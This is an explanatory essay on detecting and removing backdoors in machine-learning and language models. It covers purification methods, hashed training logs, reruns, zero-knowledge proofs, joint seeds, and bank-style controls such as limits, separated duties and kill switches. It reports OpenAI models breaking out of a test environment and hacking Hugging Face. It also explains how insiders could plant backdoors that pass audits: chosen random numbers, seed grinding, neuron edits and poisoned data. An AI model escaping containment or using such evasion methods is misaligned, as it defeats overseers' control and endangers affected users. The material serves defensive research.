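The planter's choice of which accurate model to supply must have practically no effect on how the treated model behaves. This requires the supplied model to be accurate on ordinary inputs, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. It also requires the right answers to follow a simple pattern of a known type, which the defender usually has to assume. The treatment must also take fewer resources than training a new model, since a defender with clean data could otherwise train one instead.

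Suppose the right answer is a linear function, such as a house price that is a weighted sum of n features. The defender picks two random points on a straight line through the house being priced, chosen so that each looks like an ordinary house on its own. If the points are 8 and 10 units away and the model's answers are 26 and 30, the price rises by 2 per unit, so the answer for the original house is 26 − 8 × 2 = 10. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, so a few falsified answers don't change the result.

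This process magnifies small errors. If the second answer were 30.1, the result would be 9.6, so an error of 0.1 would become 0.4. With many features, random points tend to lie far from the original and close to each other, and the theorem allows errors to grow by a factor of 20n. A planter can also control where the answer falls within that margin. An improved version removes this systematic bias by comparing the model with clean samples.

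Another theorem covers inputs made of n entries that are each 1 or −1. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some chosen entries. Suppose every weight in the true function is either zero or at least 0.3 in size, and that neither the true function nor the model has a mean squared error above 0.0025. Then the planter can have changed each weight by at most 0.1. In the model, the weights that should be nonzero are still at least 0.2 in size and those that should be zero are at most 0.1, so a search that keeps every parity with a weight above 0.15 in size finds exactly the parities in the true function. The defender then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from clean samples, so nothing the planter chose remains.

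| Right answers close to | Clean samples needed | Accuracy the model needs on most inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function of n numbers | None | 20n times finer than the answer's tolerance | One answer at a time |
| A linear function with harmless random noise | Some | About n^0.9 times finer | One answer at a time, without bias |
| A polynomial of degree d | None | About (nd²)^d times finer | One answer at a time |
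| A sum of parities with weights of at least τ | Some | Mean squared error of at most (τ/6)² | A whole new model |

These requirements are hard to meet. For a polynomial of degree 3 in 100 numbers, the model's error would have to be about 700 million times smaller than the error the defender will accept in the final answer. The parity theorem's method covers shallow decision trees, and for those about 10 questions deep it takes much less computation than any known way of learning from samples. But with 1,000 entries, it needs a yes-or-no model that is wrong on at most one input in 36 million, counting ordinary mistakes as well as planted ones.

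All four theorems also assume that ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a known region. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the right answers follow no pattern, neutralising a backdoor takes about as many examples as learning from scratch, because one answer gives no information about the others.

### Why a chatbot is harder to correct

Self-correction works for addition because the random number cancels out. Nobody knows a similar identity for a request such as "review this change to our payment software". The defender would need a set of random, ordinary requests whose answers together determine the answer to this one, but reviews of other people's code reveal nothing about this change.

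Rewording the request resembles adding noise. It may remove a trigger that is an odd phrase, but if the trigger is a fact, such as the year or the supplier's name, every faithful rewording will contain it. A defender can replace a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the supplier's name, with a random one, but has to know in advance which details are irrelevant.

Even with a suitable set of requests, the answers would be hard to combine. A task like code review may produce no majority answer, because two good reviews are hardly ever identical in the way that two correct sums are. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and leave open whether any broad class of real-world data has the structure that self-correction needs.

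### Disarming triggers in language models

Methods for language models therefore edit the weights instead, without comparable proofs. Many of them rely on evidence that different backdoors change the same parts of a model. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report of 8 November, describes three defences that cut the success rate of attacks from nearly 100% to 10% or less in some tests. One of them, from *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026), is for a defender who has neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model.

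Li and Kim first looked for where a backdoor is located. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, followed by an MLP part that transforms the numbers for each word separately. In a poisoned version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, undoing the poisoned changes to the MLPs removed the backdoor, but undoing those to attention did not. Undoing the MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive layers was not enough. The backdoor still worked even when Li and Kim shuffled the changes between layers, so the link between trigger and response must exist in many places.

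Their defence starts by making several copies of the suspicious model. Li and Kim plant a different backdoor in each copy, with its own trigger and bad response, and train a matching control on clean data alone. Subtracting the control's weights from the backdoored copy's leaves roughly what the planted backdoor changed:

Δ = weights after poisoned training − weights after clean training

The original model's weights cancel, so it doesn't matter if they already contain a backdoor. Li and Kim then look for components that change in all the copies, remove or reset those components in the suspicious model, and fine-tune it briefly to restore its fluency. They tested this on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and backdoors that changed the tone of answers, caused refusals or inserted code. They report that the method consistently removed the backdoors and preserved the models' general abilities.

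The method works only if the unknown backdoor uses the same components as the backdoors the defender plants. That is plausible when both come from fine-tuning on bad examples, but there is much less reason to expect it of a signature check that an engineer wrote directly into the weights.

Antipov's report also covers a defence that acts during fine-tuning, when a contractor's poisoned examples would enter. The developer adds several blocks to the model, steers any planted behaviour into one of them, and switches that block off before release. In most tests, across four model families, this cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 0% and 10%.

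Other results from 2026 look just as good. *BackFlush* (2026) reports a drop from 95–99% to under 1% for triggers that included typos, repeated words and phrases. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports 0% in every setting for models that handle images and text, using only 64 clean examples. *Backdoor Collapse* (2026) plants known triggers and then trains the model to ignore them, much as Huang and colleagues did, and reports an average of 4.41%.

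Such methods do not always transfer to other kinds of model. When Huang and colleagues trained agents to ignore one known backdoor, 52 of the 60 others in the same models disappeared too. But *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) applied their method to a retriever, a model that finds documents for an AI agent's searches. The method removed the defender's own backdoor, but the original survived. A defender who could test only the known trigger would have concluded that the method had worked.

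### Is the treatment harmless?

Another defence in Antipov's report works on adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of an unchanged model. It finds and removes the directions in the adapter through which a backdoor seems to act. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tested this kind of removal and found that its side effects depended on how closely the backdoor was tied to the adapter's legitimate task. Removal raised the share of answers in the required format from 50.0% to 91.7% on ordinary poisoned adapters, but lowered it from 100% to 86% on one adapter whose normal format was closely tied to the backdoor.

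The same paper tried the treatment on an adapter that had no backdoor and had been trained to give short replies. The treatment removed about 41% of the adapter's total squared weight, and the average reply length rose from 56 to 119 characters. The treatment therefore fails the handwashing test. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* recommends using it only on adapters that look suspicious in behavioural tests, but a backdoor that those tests miss would go untreated.

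*Plato's Form* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's weights with patterns from a collection of known backdoors and removes only what matches. The paper reports that this leaves clean models about as capable as before, which makes it safer to use on every model. However, the method may miss a backdoor that resembles nothing in the collection.

### Paying out only when two calculations agree

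A bank can protect a large payment by having two teams calculate the amount separately and paying only if their figures match. It doesn't need to know whether either team is dishonest, because a fraudster would have to corrupt both.

*CleanGen* (2024) applies a similar idea to text. A backdoored model gives a high probability to the words its attacker wants, so CleanGen compares the main model's probabilities with those of a second, weaker reference model as the main model writes. Where the main model's probabilities look suspiciously high by comparison, CleanGen substitutes the reference model's words. This defence worked even when a different attacker had backdoored the reference model.

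This defence may fail if both models respond to the same trigger, so the reference model has to be independent. At Barings, the client data feed could not be used to check the funding requests, because both came from Leeson. Two language models trained on the same web pages could likewise share a backdoor if those pages included a few hundred poisoned documents.

Agreement is also more informative for a payment, because there is only one right amount. Suppose two models without backdoors each make the right decision on 97% of invoices, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 58 invoices in every 1,000, all of which someone will have to check. CleanGen uses the probabilities of individual words, so it can tolerate differences in phrasing, but this makes it weaker against a backdoor whose output is an ordinary answer. If the code reviewer from the first example writes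 "approved" when its trigger appears, the reference model may also give "approved" a fairly high probability, and CleanGen would leave it in place.

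## Reconciling the training process instead of the finished model

Once the developer has fixed the data, its order, the code, the settings and the random numbers, training is a long calculation with one right answer, so two honest calculations of the same run should give the same weights. A model's behaviour offers no such definite quantity to reconcile, because even two models without backdoors will sometimes disagree about an invoice. The developer still needs a second record of the training run to compare with its own. An outsider could keep hashes of every step, someone else could repeat part of the run, or the developer could produce a cryptographic proof that it did the computation it describes.

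### A hash for every step

Comparing file hashes daily doesn't work during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no approved hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, discuss recording the whole process instead. For each step, the developer might keep the weights before and after, the gradients, the settings, the loss, the batch of training data and the random seed, which is the number from which software generates its random numbers.

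Such a record would take up 20 million gigabytes for a model with 100 billion two-byte weights trained for 100,000 steps, because each copy of the weights takes 200 gigabytes. The hashes of all those copies would fit into 6.4 megabytes. A developer can therefore hash every step and keep a full copy, called a checkpoint, only now and then. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues did this at the company Gensyn for a model with 1.6 billion weights, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps (*OPEN-1B*, 2026). Hashing took about 6 seconds of each 28-second step, but they expect to remove nearly all of this delay by computing the hashes on the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the training.

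Each entry in the log can also include the hash of the previous entry. Anyone who later alters the entry for step 300 must also alter every entry after it, and an outsider who received the entries as they were made will see the difference. A break in the chain of hashes means that somebody has changed or lost part of the log since it was written.

The log is much weaker against an engineer who falsifies an entry as it is recorded. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons*, Microsoft's account of direct weight edits, reports that an attacker has to edit fewer than ten neurons. Suppose an engineer makes such an edit just after step 300 and lets the log record the edited weights as that step's result. Every hash will match, because the outsider only has a copy of what the engineer's own software reported. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) draws the same distinction for a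 smaller system: an intact chain of hashes and an exact replay show that nobody altered the record afterwards, but they don't establish that the claimed training procedure produced it or that the logging software recorded the run accurately.

A signature on an entry only shows whose credentials someone used. In June 2026, the attackers behind the Miasma worm took over a publishing system's credentials and released 32 poisoned software packages with supply-chain integrity signatures, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*.

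### Where the record has to start

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can keep a perfect record of its own work and still end up with a backdoor. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can turn coding agents against their users, including by triggering remote code execution (running an attacker's commands on someone else's computer). The company's log would accurately record the starting checkpoint, the training data and the result, even if the checkpoint or data were poisoned.

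For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne want the record to extend back to the sources. The developer would keep the address and time of collection for text from the web, and the name of the model for text that a model wrote. It would also log every filter or change it applied to either kind.

Records of sources help more with investigating an incident than with preventing one. Banerjee and Aarne recount a case from 2025 in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it. Users could then get around the model's safety rules. Hashes of the training data would have matched, since DeepSeek did train on those files. But once someone identifies the malicious text, a developer with good records can look up which of its models were trained on it.

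The filters that should catch such text need their own check, because an insider can weaken them. Banerjee and Aarne suggest slipping known bad samples into the incoming data. If the samples get through, someone may have tampered with the filter.

### Why a rerun gives different numbers

To catch the false entry at step 300, somebody has to load the weights from step 299, repeat the step and compare the results. Even a correctly recorded step usually fails this test on different hardware, because different machines round numbers differently.

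Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit number format that GPUs often use. The largest number in this format is 65,504, and its neighbours are 32 apart at that size, so 65,503 rounds to 65,504. The order of addition then changes the answer:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

A GPU splits a long sum into parts and adds them in an order that depends on its design. Badash and colleagues gave two Nvidia GPUs the same short multiplication, whose exact answer is 0.002. The A100 returned 0.0020 and the L40S returned 0. Over thousands of steps such differences build up, and two honest runs end with different weights and completely different hashes. Many training programs have a "deterministic" setting that makes a run repeatable, but only on the same kind of machine, which an independent auditor will rarely have.

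The developer can avoid this by giving up some speed. Donaghy and colleagues made every sum run in a fixed order on every device. They also replaced the usual random number generators, which produce different sequences on different chips, with one that calculates each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. A laptop can then repeat a step from a 48-GPU cluster and get the same hash. Badash and colleagues change nothing on the developer's GPUs and instead imitate their arithmetic on an ordinary processor. Their program reproduced every large matrix multiplication they tried, on three generations of Nvidia hardware. But it covers only matrix multiplication, and the auditor has to know which GPU the developer used.

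Another approach is to accept small differences. *OVIG* (2026) compares the gradients from the two runs and allows for the drift that honest hardware causes. It criticises earlier methods that reduce a whole stretch of training to one distance between the final weights, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose two honest runs of a model with a billion weights differ by 0.00001 in each weight. The total distance is

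√(1,000,000,000) × 0.00001 ≈ 0.32

An engineer then changes all 4,000 weights in each of ten neurons by 0.001. This raises the total distance to 0.37, so the model would still pass a check with a tolerance of 0.4. An auditor who compared the weights one by one would see 40,000 of them differ by a hundred times the normal drift. A tolerance lets an insider hide some changes, and how much they can hide depends on what the auditor measures.

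### How much of the run to repeat

Exact reproducibility slows training. Gensyn's run took 27.8 days, and ordinary software on the same machines would have processed text about five times as fast, or nearly seven times as fast if we count the time spent hashing. Partly for this reason, the model trained on only a tenth as much text as a comparable open model and did worse on standard tests.

Repeating the run is slower still for an auditor with less hardware. At the reported speeds, a single GPU of the same type would need about 15 minutes per step, or about 2.4 years for the roughly 85,000 steps. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many independent auditors to check a few steps each. These auditors would all use Gensyn's proprietary arithmetic library, so an error or hidden function in it could affect the original run and every rerun in the same way.

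A single auditor can instead repeat a random sample of training segments. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer first commits to the checkpoints by publishing a combined hash. A random number generated afterward, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain, then determines which segments the auditor repeats, so the trainer cannot confine any cheating to segments that nobody will check.

Suppose a training run has 850 segments of 100 steps each. If an engineer tampered with 85 of them, rerunning 28 random segments gives an auditor a 95% chance of hitting at least one. If the engineer tampered with only one, the auditor has to rerun 808 for the same chance. Random sampling works well against a supplier who skips work to save money, because that supplier has to falsify many segments, but a backdoor may need only one. *ReplayAudit* (2026) studies how to choose segments more effectively, using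 a sealed record of how much the loss and the weights changed to rank them for rerunning. An unusually large change would then attract attention, though an engineer who knew the ranking rule could make several smaller changes instead.

The most thorough option is to have a second team repeat the whole training run, which doubles the cost. *Verde* (2025) shows how the parties can then trace a break. They compare hashes from 100 evenly spaced checkpoints and find the first that differs, which narrows 85,000 steps to 850. They repeat those 850 steps with 100 new checkpoints, which leaves about nine steps to check one at a time. This takes about 1% of the original computation, and a referee only has to recalculate a single step to decide who is wrong.

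When the arithmetic is exactly reproducible, a break means that the recorded data, code and starting weights did not produce the recorded result. Faulty hardware or a gap in the log could explain this, but there are few other innocent explanations. Donaghy and colleagues correctly conclude that such audits can catch backdoors introduced through undisclosed data. But if an employee put 250 poisoned documents into the official dataset, the rerun will use the same documents and reproduce the same backdoor.

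### Proving the computation without showing it

A rerun requires the developer to show its data and weights to someone else, which commercial developers are reluctant to do. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The developer commits to the data and weights by publishing short fingerprints of them, then produces a proof that a stated computation produced the weights from the data. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the data or the weights.

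Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain why checking the work takes so much less computation than repeating it. Most of the work consists of long sums, which the auditor can check with a protocol called sumcheck. In each round, the auditor sends a random challenge, and the developer's answer halves the number of terms still in question. A sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds, and a developer who lied about the total will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer in one of them.

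The developer does nearly all the computation. For adapters on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one training step takes two to four minutes on one GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps, which might take a few minutes, would take 34 to 69 hours to prove. If proving full training took the same multiple of the training time, Gensyn's 27.8-day run would take 76 years to prove on the same machines. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes the difficulty of proving training to its length, its randomness and the way each step depends on the last.

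Some newer proofs take much less computation because they cover less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed model reaches a stated score, such as a particular loss, on given inputs. Xia and colleagues report that proving the main operations for a model with 13 billion parameters takes 131 seconds, regardless of the number of training steps. But the proof only adds a cryptographic guarantee to the bank's test on held-back loan applications, and a backdoored model would still pass that test.

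Secure hardware is a faster alternative. A chip with a protected area can sign a statement about the code and data it ran. The auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area, and *OVIG* calls this an "important but incomplete trust boundary".

A failed proof is a serious break, because it shows that the committed inputs did not lead to the committed result under the stated procedure. A valid proof leaves an insider the same opportunity to plant a backdoor as a rerun does, because neither checks the inputs, which include the random numbers.

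### An engineer who controls the random numbers

The random-feature backdoor of 2022 showed that if someone chose the random numbers used in training, the model can contain a backdoor even when the training procedure was followed correctly and the data was not tampered with. The developer therefore has to control where those numbers come from.

An engineer could train a payment classifier with 64 input entries and 1,200 random features, the same size as the one Collins and colleagues built. The log has a space for the 76,800 random numbers that define the features, and the engineer could fill it with numbers drawn around a secret key.

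An auditor first checks the log. The hashes of the data, code and random numbers all match the outsider's copies, because the engineer recorded the chosen numbers from the start. General statistical tests on the numbers also show nothing unusual.

The auditor then reruns the training with the recorded numbers and gets bit-for-bit identical weights. A zero-knowledge proof would succeed too. The auditor has compared everything and found no break, because the backdoor is in both records.

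Suppose the rules require a seed and a standard, published generator instead of a list of numbers. The auditor can regenerate all 76,800 numbers in a moment, and the engineer's list will not match. The engineer can still choose the seed, but this does little to help them plant the random-feature backdoor. With the tolerance that Collins and colleagues used, each feature has a 20% chance of suiting a given key by luck, so a typical seed gives about 240 suitable features out of 1,200. The best of a billion seeds would give about 320, and finding a seed that gives all 1,200 would take around 10⁸³⁹ attempts.

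Choosing the seed is more useful for cruder purposes. The engineer could train 20 models from 20 seeds and submit whichever one approves a friend's invoices. If each model has a 1 in 20 chance of making that mistake, the engineer has a 64% chance of getting at least one that does. The seed also matters for poisoning because, in Gensyn's system, it determines the order of the training documents. Souly and colleagues found that the way poisoned examples were spread through the data affected how quickly a backdoor faded.

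A joint seed removes this choice. The engineer picks a secret number, say 417, and gives the auditor its hash. The auditor replies with a number of their own, say 886. The engineer then reveals 417, the auditor checks it against the hash, and both add the numbers and keep the last three digits:

417 + 886 = 1,303, so the seed is 303

As long as one of them picks at random, every seed is equally likely, whatever the other does. In practice, the numbers have to be much longer than three digits, or the auditor could hash all thousand possibilities and find the engineer's number before replying.

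The engineer still learns the seed first, and can ask for another draw after refusing to reveal the number or blaming a crash. Each new draw is another chance at a convenient seed, so the log has to include abandoned draws and runs as well as the one that produced the model. An engineer who needed 20 attempts to start one training run would have to explain why.

### Who should supply the randomness?

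Goldwasser and colleagues name three remedies in their 2022 paper. The checker can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them fairly, or several servers can generate them together, provided at least one server is honest.

The first remedy is the simplest and suits a bank that buys a model for its own use, since the bank has no reason to plant a backdoor in its own classifier. It suits an outside auditor less well, because an auditor who supplies the actual numbers could generate them using their own secret key and would then hold a backdoor to a client's model. In the second, the trainer could derive the seed from a public value that did not exist when it fixed the code and data, much as *SciCheck* picks its segments. The third is the joint seed with more participants, and it works best when the developer and its auditor have reason to distrust each other.

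A fair draw also guards against the backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues hid in a random first layer, which even an auditor with unlimited computing power can fail to detect. If the seed is chosen jointly, the first layer may still have weaknesses, but the engineer is no more likely than anyone else to find them.

All this assumes that somebody other than the trainer has prescribed the training method. Goldwasser and colleagues consider it much harder to check a trainer who also contributes the expertise, and they leave that case for future work. An engineer who designs the method can choose the architecture, the data mixture, the filters and hundreds of settings, many of which have no single correct value. A rerun confirms that the company followed the engineer's design but not that the design was good, just as a trade ticket confirms that a trader carried out an order but not that the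 order was a good idea.

This is normal at an AI developer, because the people who run the training usually helped design it. A second engineer can review the design and ask the reason for each unusual choice, but that means judging the design rather than comparing records.

### What could an outside auditor sign?

The question has become practical for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, they and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines of 31 December for hiring outside auditors and 31 January 2027 for setting minimum standards for internal controls. The Jerusalem Post carries the Reuters report under the title *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

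*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that board reviews are also due in January. The companies must also publish a plan for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December, according to *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (中财网, 2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is no penalty for missing a date.

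"Monitoring model safety" is a vague phrase, and an auditor's report is only as useful as the specific statements in it. Some of these statements depend on records that must be made during training, so an auditor who arrives on 31 December, after the model has been trained, can't sign them.

| Statement | Model trained before the auditor arrived | New model, with records from the first step |
|---|---|---|
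| The file in use is the approved file | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody has altered the training log | Only since an outsider first held the hashes | Yes |
| The recorded inputs produced these weights | Only if the developer kept the inputs and can reproduce the arithmetic | Yes, for the steps that the auditor repeats |
| No one person chose the random numbers | No, unless the developer already used a joint draw | Yes, if the log includes every abandoned draw |
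| The training data contains no poison | No | No |
| The model has no backdoor | No | No |

The January standards could make the first four statements possible for future models. Outside hashes and a joint seed add little overhead, and a developer could introduce both before its next training run. Exact reruns require exact arithmetic, which at Gensyn's current speeds would take five to seven times as much computing for the same training. A developer might therefore reserve it for fine-tuning, where runs are short and a few hundred bad examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

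## Limits, separated duties and reserves for a model that cannot be checked

No auditor can certify that a model has no backdoor or that a trader is honest. Banks also lend to people whose intentions they cannot see, and own rarely traded assets whose value they have to estimate with their own models. Much of what matters in a bank cannot be counted, and banks have other controls for it. It may therefore seem unfair to compare an AI developer with a clerk counting futures contracts.

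The objection is right about banks. Reconciliation fails there too when the disputed item is a valuation.

### Two values for the same contracts

In early 2012, a London office of JPMorgan Chase held a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank and its trading partners agreed on which contracts it held, but the contracts' value was less clear. Dealers quoted one price to buy and a higher price to sell, and the office normally recorded the midpoint. As losses grew, its traders began to record prices nearer the end of that range that made the losses look smaller.

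Suppose dealers quote prices from 98.0 to 98.4 for a holding with a face value of $10 billion. Recording 98.4 instead of the midpoint, 98.2, hides a $20 million loss, yet a dealer did quote 98.4.

In 2013 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described how one trader had used a spreadsheet to track the gap between the losses the office reported and the losses at midpoint prices. By 16 March 2012 the office had reported losses of $161 million for the year. At midpoint prices they would have been $593 million. A separate group at the bank was supposed to check the prices, but it accepted any within a tolerance. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the group was ineffective and not independent enough of the traders.

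Comparing the office's prices with those used elsewhere did reveal discrepancies. Trading partners disputed how much collateral the bank owed, by as much as $690 million in total, and JPMorgan's own investment bank was valuing the same kinds of contract differently. In May the bank's controllers still concluded that the office's prices were consistent with industry practice. The bank changed its mind in July, after emails and recorded calls raised doubts about whether the traders had valued the contracts in good faith, and cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

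A strange answer from an AI model is much more like the trader's price of 98.4 than the fifty missing contracts. The missing contracts are an error regardless of anyone's intent, but the price is misconduct only if the trader did not believe it, and the bank needed the recordings to determine that.

### What supervisors say about models nobody can explain

Bank supervisors accept that a bank may use a model it cannot fully explain. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. If assessing a model's theory is impractical, a bank may use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. The regulators warn that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation. When a bank has to use a model before validation is complete, they suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more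 closely. An AI developer is always in that position with backdoors, because it can never finish checking for them.

However, the April guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it does not cover language models. It is also voluntary. The regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use these systems, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version of the guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

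British guidance has no such exclusion. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* in 2023. The principles apply to models built with any technology at banks that calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA treats a model as riskier if it is hard to explain or its output is hard to anticipate. It expects the people who validate a model to have had no part in developing it and no stake in its approval.

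Explanation software does not solve the problem. Popular tools score how much each input contributed to a model's result, but they assume that the inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true of real data. For example, someone's income and the size of their mortgage usually rise together, and a tool may credit the wrong one. The PRA discussed AI with 21 firms in October 2025 and concluded in the slides from those meetings, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), that such tools are "likely to mislead".

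All this guidance is mainly about unintended error. The most useful idea for dealing with a possible saboteur comes from a framework that the OCC (2026) gave its examiners in November. The framework, which uses the administration's term "Super Intelligence" for AI, suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, the power the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, regardless of its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. A bank can make a complete list of a model's permissions even though nobody can list all its possible behaviours.

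The OCC framework does not bind banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). In Britain, most participants at the Bank of England's AI roundtables saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules, according to a Bank letter reproduced by RegAlert.

### Limits on what a model can do

A position limit caps how much a trader can hold, whatever the trader is thinking. The same approach works for a model that pays invoices. Suppose separate software blocks any payments beyond $1 million a day, and the bank's staff would notice fraudulent payments within five days. Then

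largest loss = daily limit × days until someone notices = $1 million × 5 = $5 million

A limit caps the bank's loss whether the trigger is an odd phrase or a digital signature, and the bank does not need to find a backdoor or know how likely one is. But the limit must be outside the model, and the people who trained the model must not be able to change it. It must also apply to the total across all copies of the model. If the bank runs 200 copies with a separate $5 million limit for each, one trigger could work on all of them, and the largest loss rises to $1 billion.

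A limit also has to be enforced. The Senate subcommittee found that JPMorgan's portfolio had exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and managers had let the trading continue. Barings set no limit on the money it sent to Singapore, and the Reserve Bank of Australia noted that this funding had reached twice the group's capital just before the collapse.

AI developers can limit network access and computer permissions as well as spending. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then restricted network access further, isolated untrusted code more strongly and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account always holds instead of receiving for one task. Help Net Security's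 *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* lists these changes and adds that the strictest controls apply to the company's Astra models because of their hacking ability. Nobody has suggested that a backdoor caused the incident, but the same restrictions would apply to a model that had one.

Limits offer much less protection against the code reviewer that approves flawed changes to payment software, because approving changes is its job and a single wrong approval could cost more than any daily spending limit. The developer could let it raise objections but not approve anything, so that a person would still read every change. A backdoor could then do little more than keep the model silent about a flaw, but this restriction also removes most of the reason for having the model. The same difficulty applies to any system that is useful because it has broad permissions.

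### How many people would have to collude?

Suppose 50 employees can each alter a model before release, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to plant a backdoor. The chance that at least one is willing is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If every alteration needs two people, at least two of the 50 must be willing, and the chance falls to about 0.12%. They would also have to find each other, which is risky. The true reduction may be smaller, because a criminal who can bribe or threaten one employee may do the same to a second, and anyone who steals a colleague's password can act as two people.

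Separated duties still work for AI models because they do not require anyone to understand the weights. A second person who signs off a batch of training data adds almost no protection, since they are unlikely to notice a few hundred poisoned documents among many millions. Separation works better when neither person can do the task alone. For example, two people can jointly draw a random seed, and two-person access to the stored weights can keep either of them from editing the weights alone.

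Training data is the hardest part to protect by separating duties. A contractor who labels examples can plant a backdoor alone, and honest engineers then unknowingly train it into the model. Web pages are even harder to protect, since the people who write them may not work for the developer.

Someone who plants a backdoor in a model may not need to keep working at the company to use it. If the model is open to the public, they can resign and type in the trigger as a customer. Leeson, by contrast, needed access to Barings's accounts every day.

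The Federal Reserve and other bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to force a change. An engineer's junior colleague may have the expertise but lack the independence and standing. At an AI developer, the person who can refuse to release a model should therefore not report to the person responsible for that model.

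### Two weeks away from the desk

In 1996 the Federal Reserve advised banks to keep staff in sensitive positions away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year, without remote access to the bank's systems. Many frauds need daily attention to stay hidden. A trader has to roll a false trade forward, answer a query from settlement or move a loss before the end of the month, and whoever takes over the desk may discover the fraud. Jérôme Kerviel, whose unauthorised bets cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, had taken only a few days off the year before.

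A backdoor in a finished model needs no upkeep. The weights stay the same while the person who planted it is on leave, so the colleague who takes over finds nothing to reconcile.

Mandatory leave might still help if the developer scheduled it around training runs instead of calendar dates. Further training often weakens a backdoor, so an employee who wants a reliable one in every new version may have to plant it again each time. If somebody else carries out every third training run from the written instructions, the employee loses a chance to do so, and that person may find an undocumented script or a private copy of the data. No one seems to have tested this, and it would not catch a backdoor already planted in a model in use.

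### Checking the largest decisions

An independent price check compares a trader's valuation with outside quotes. For an AI model, the nearest equivalents are a second calculation and a later comparison of its decisions with what happened. The April guidance calls this comparison outcomes analysis. It works well for detecting a model that is wrong on average, but a backdoor that is rarely triggered hardly affects the average.

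Suppose a model approves 100,000 loans, and 3% of them normally default. The expected number of defaults is 3,000, with a standard deviation of about 54 if the loans are independent. Twenty people who use a backdoor to get loans and never repay add about 20 defaults, which is well within the normal variation.

The bank can do better by choosing which applications to check by size. If a loan officer separately assesses every application above $1 million, a backdoor cannot get a larger loan through unless the officer also makes a mistake. The planter can stay below the threshold, but then the bank loses less than $20 million on 20 loans. The officer must work from the applicant's documents without first seeing the model's answer, because a second opinion can easily become an endorsement of the first. JPMorgan's price checkers, for example, gave the traders' prices the benefit of the doubt.

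### Stopping the model

In its slides, the PRA warns that an AI model's performance could deteriorate too abruptly for the bank to repair it. It suggests that banks approve a fallback model in advance and consider a kill switch as a last resort. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that American examiners now ask about kill switches in routine examinations.

OpenAI built a halt mechanism for its own training and research. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The mechanism works the same way whatever is in the weights.

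But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. A backdoored model that sends out $100,000 a second in small payments would send $3.5 million in that time. If the staff took an hour to notice, it would already have sent $360 million. Making the switch twice as fast would save less than $2 million, whereas noticing in half the time would save $180 million. It therefore makes sense to have something observable, such as total payments per minute, trigger the switch automatically. This would still not stop a model that steals slowly, through payments that never look unusual enough to trigger the switch.

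A company must also be able to manage without the model. OpenAI could pause some training for two weeks in August, and keep its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer, because training can be delayed. A bank cannot stop paying its customers' bills for two weeks, so it needs the fallback that the PRA recommends. That fallback should not be a fine-tuned version of the same model, because it could contain the same backdoor.

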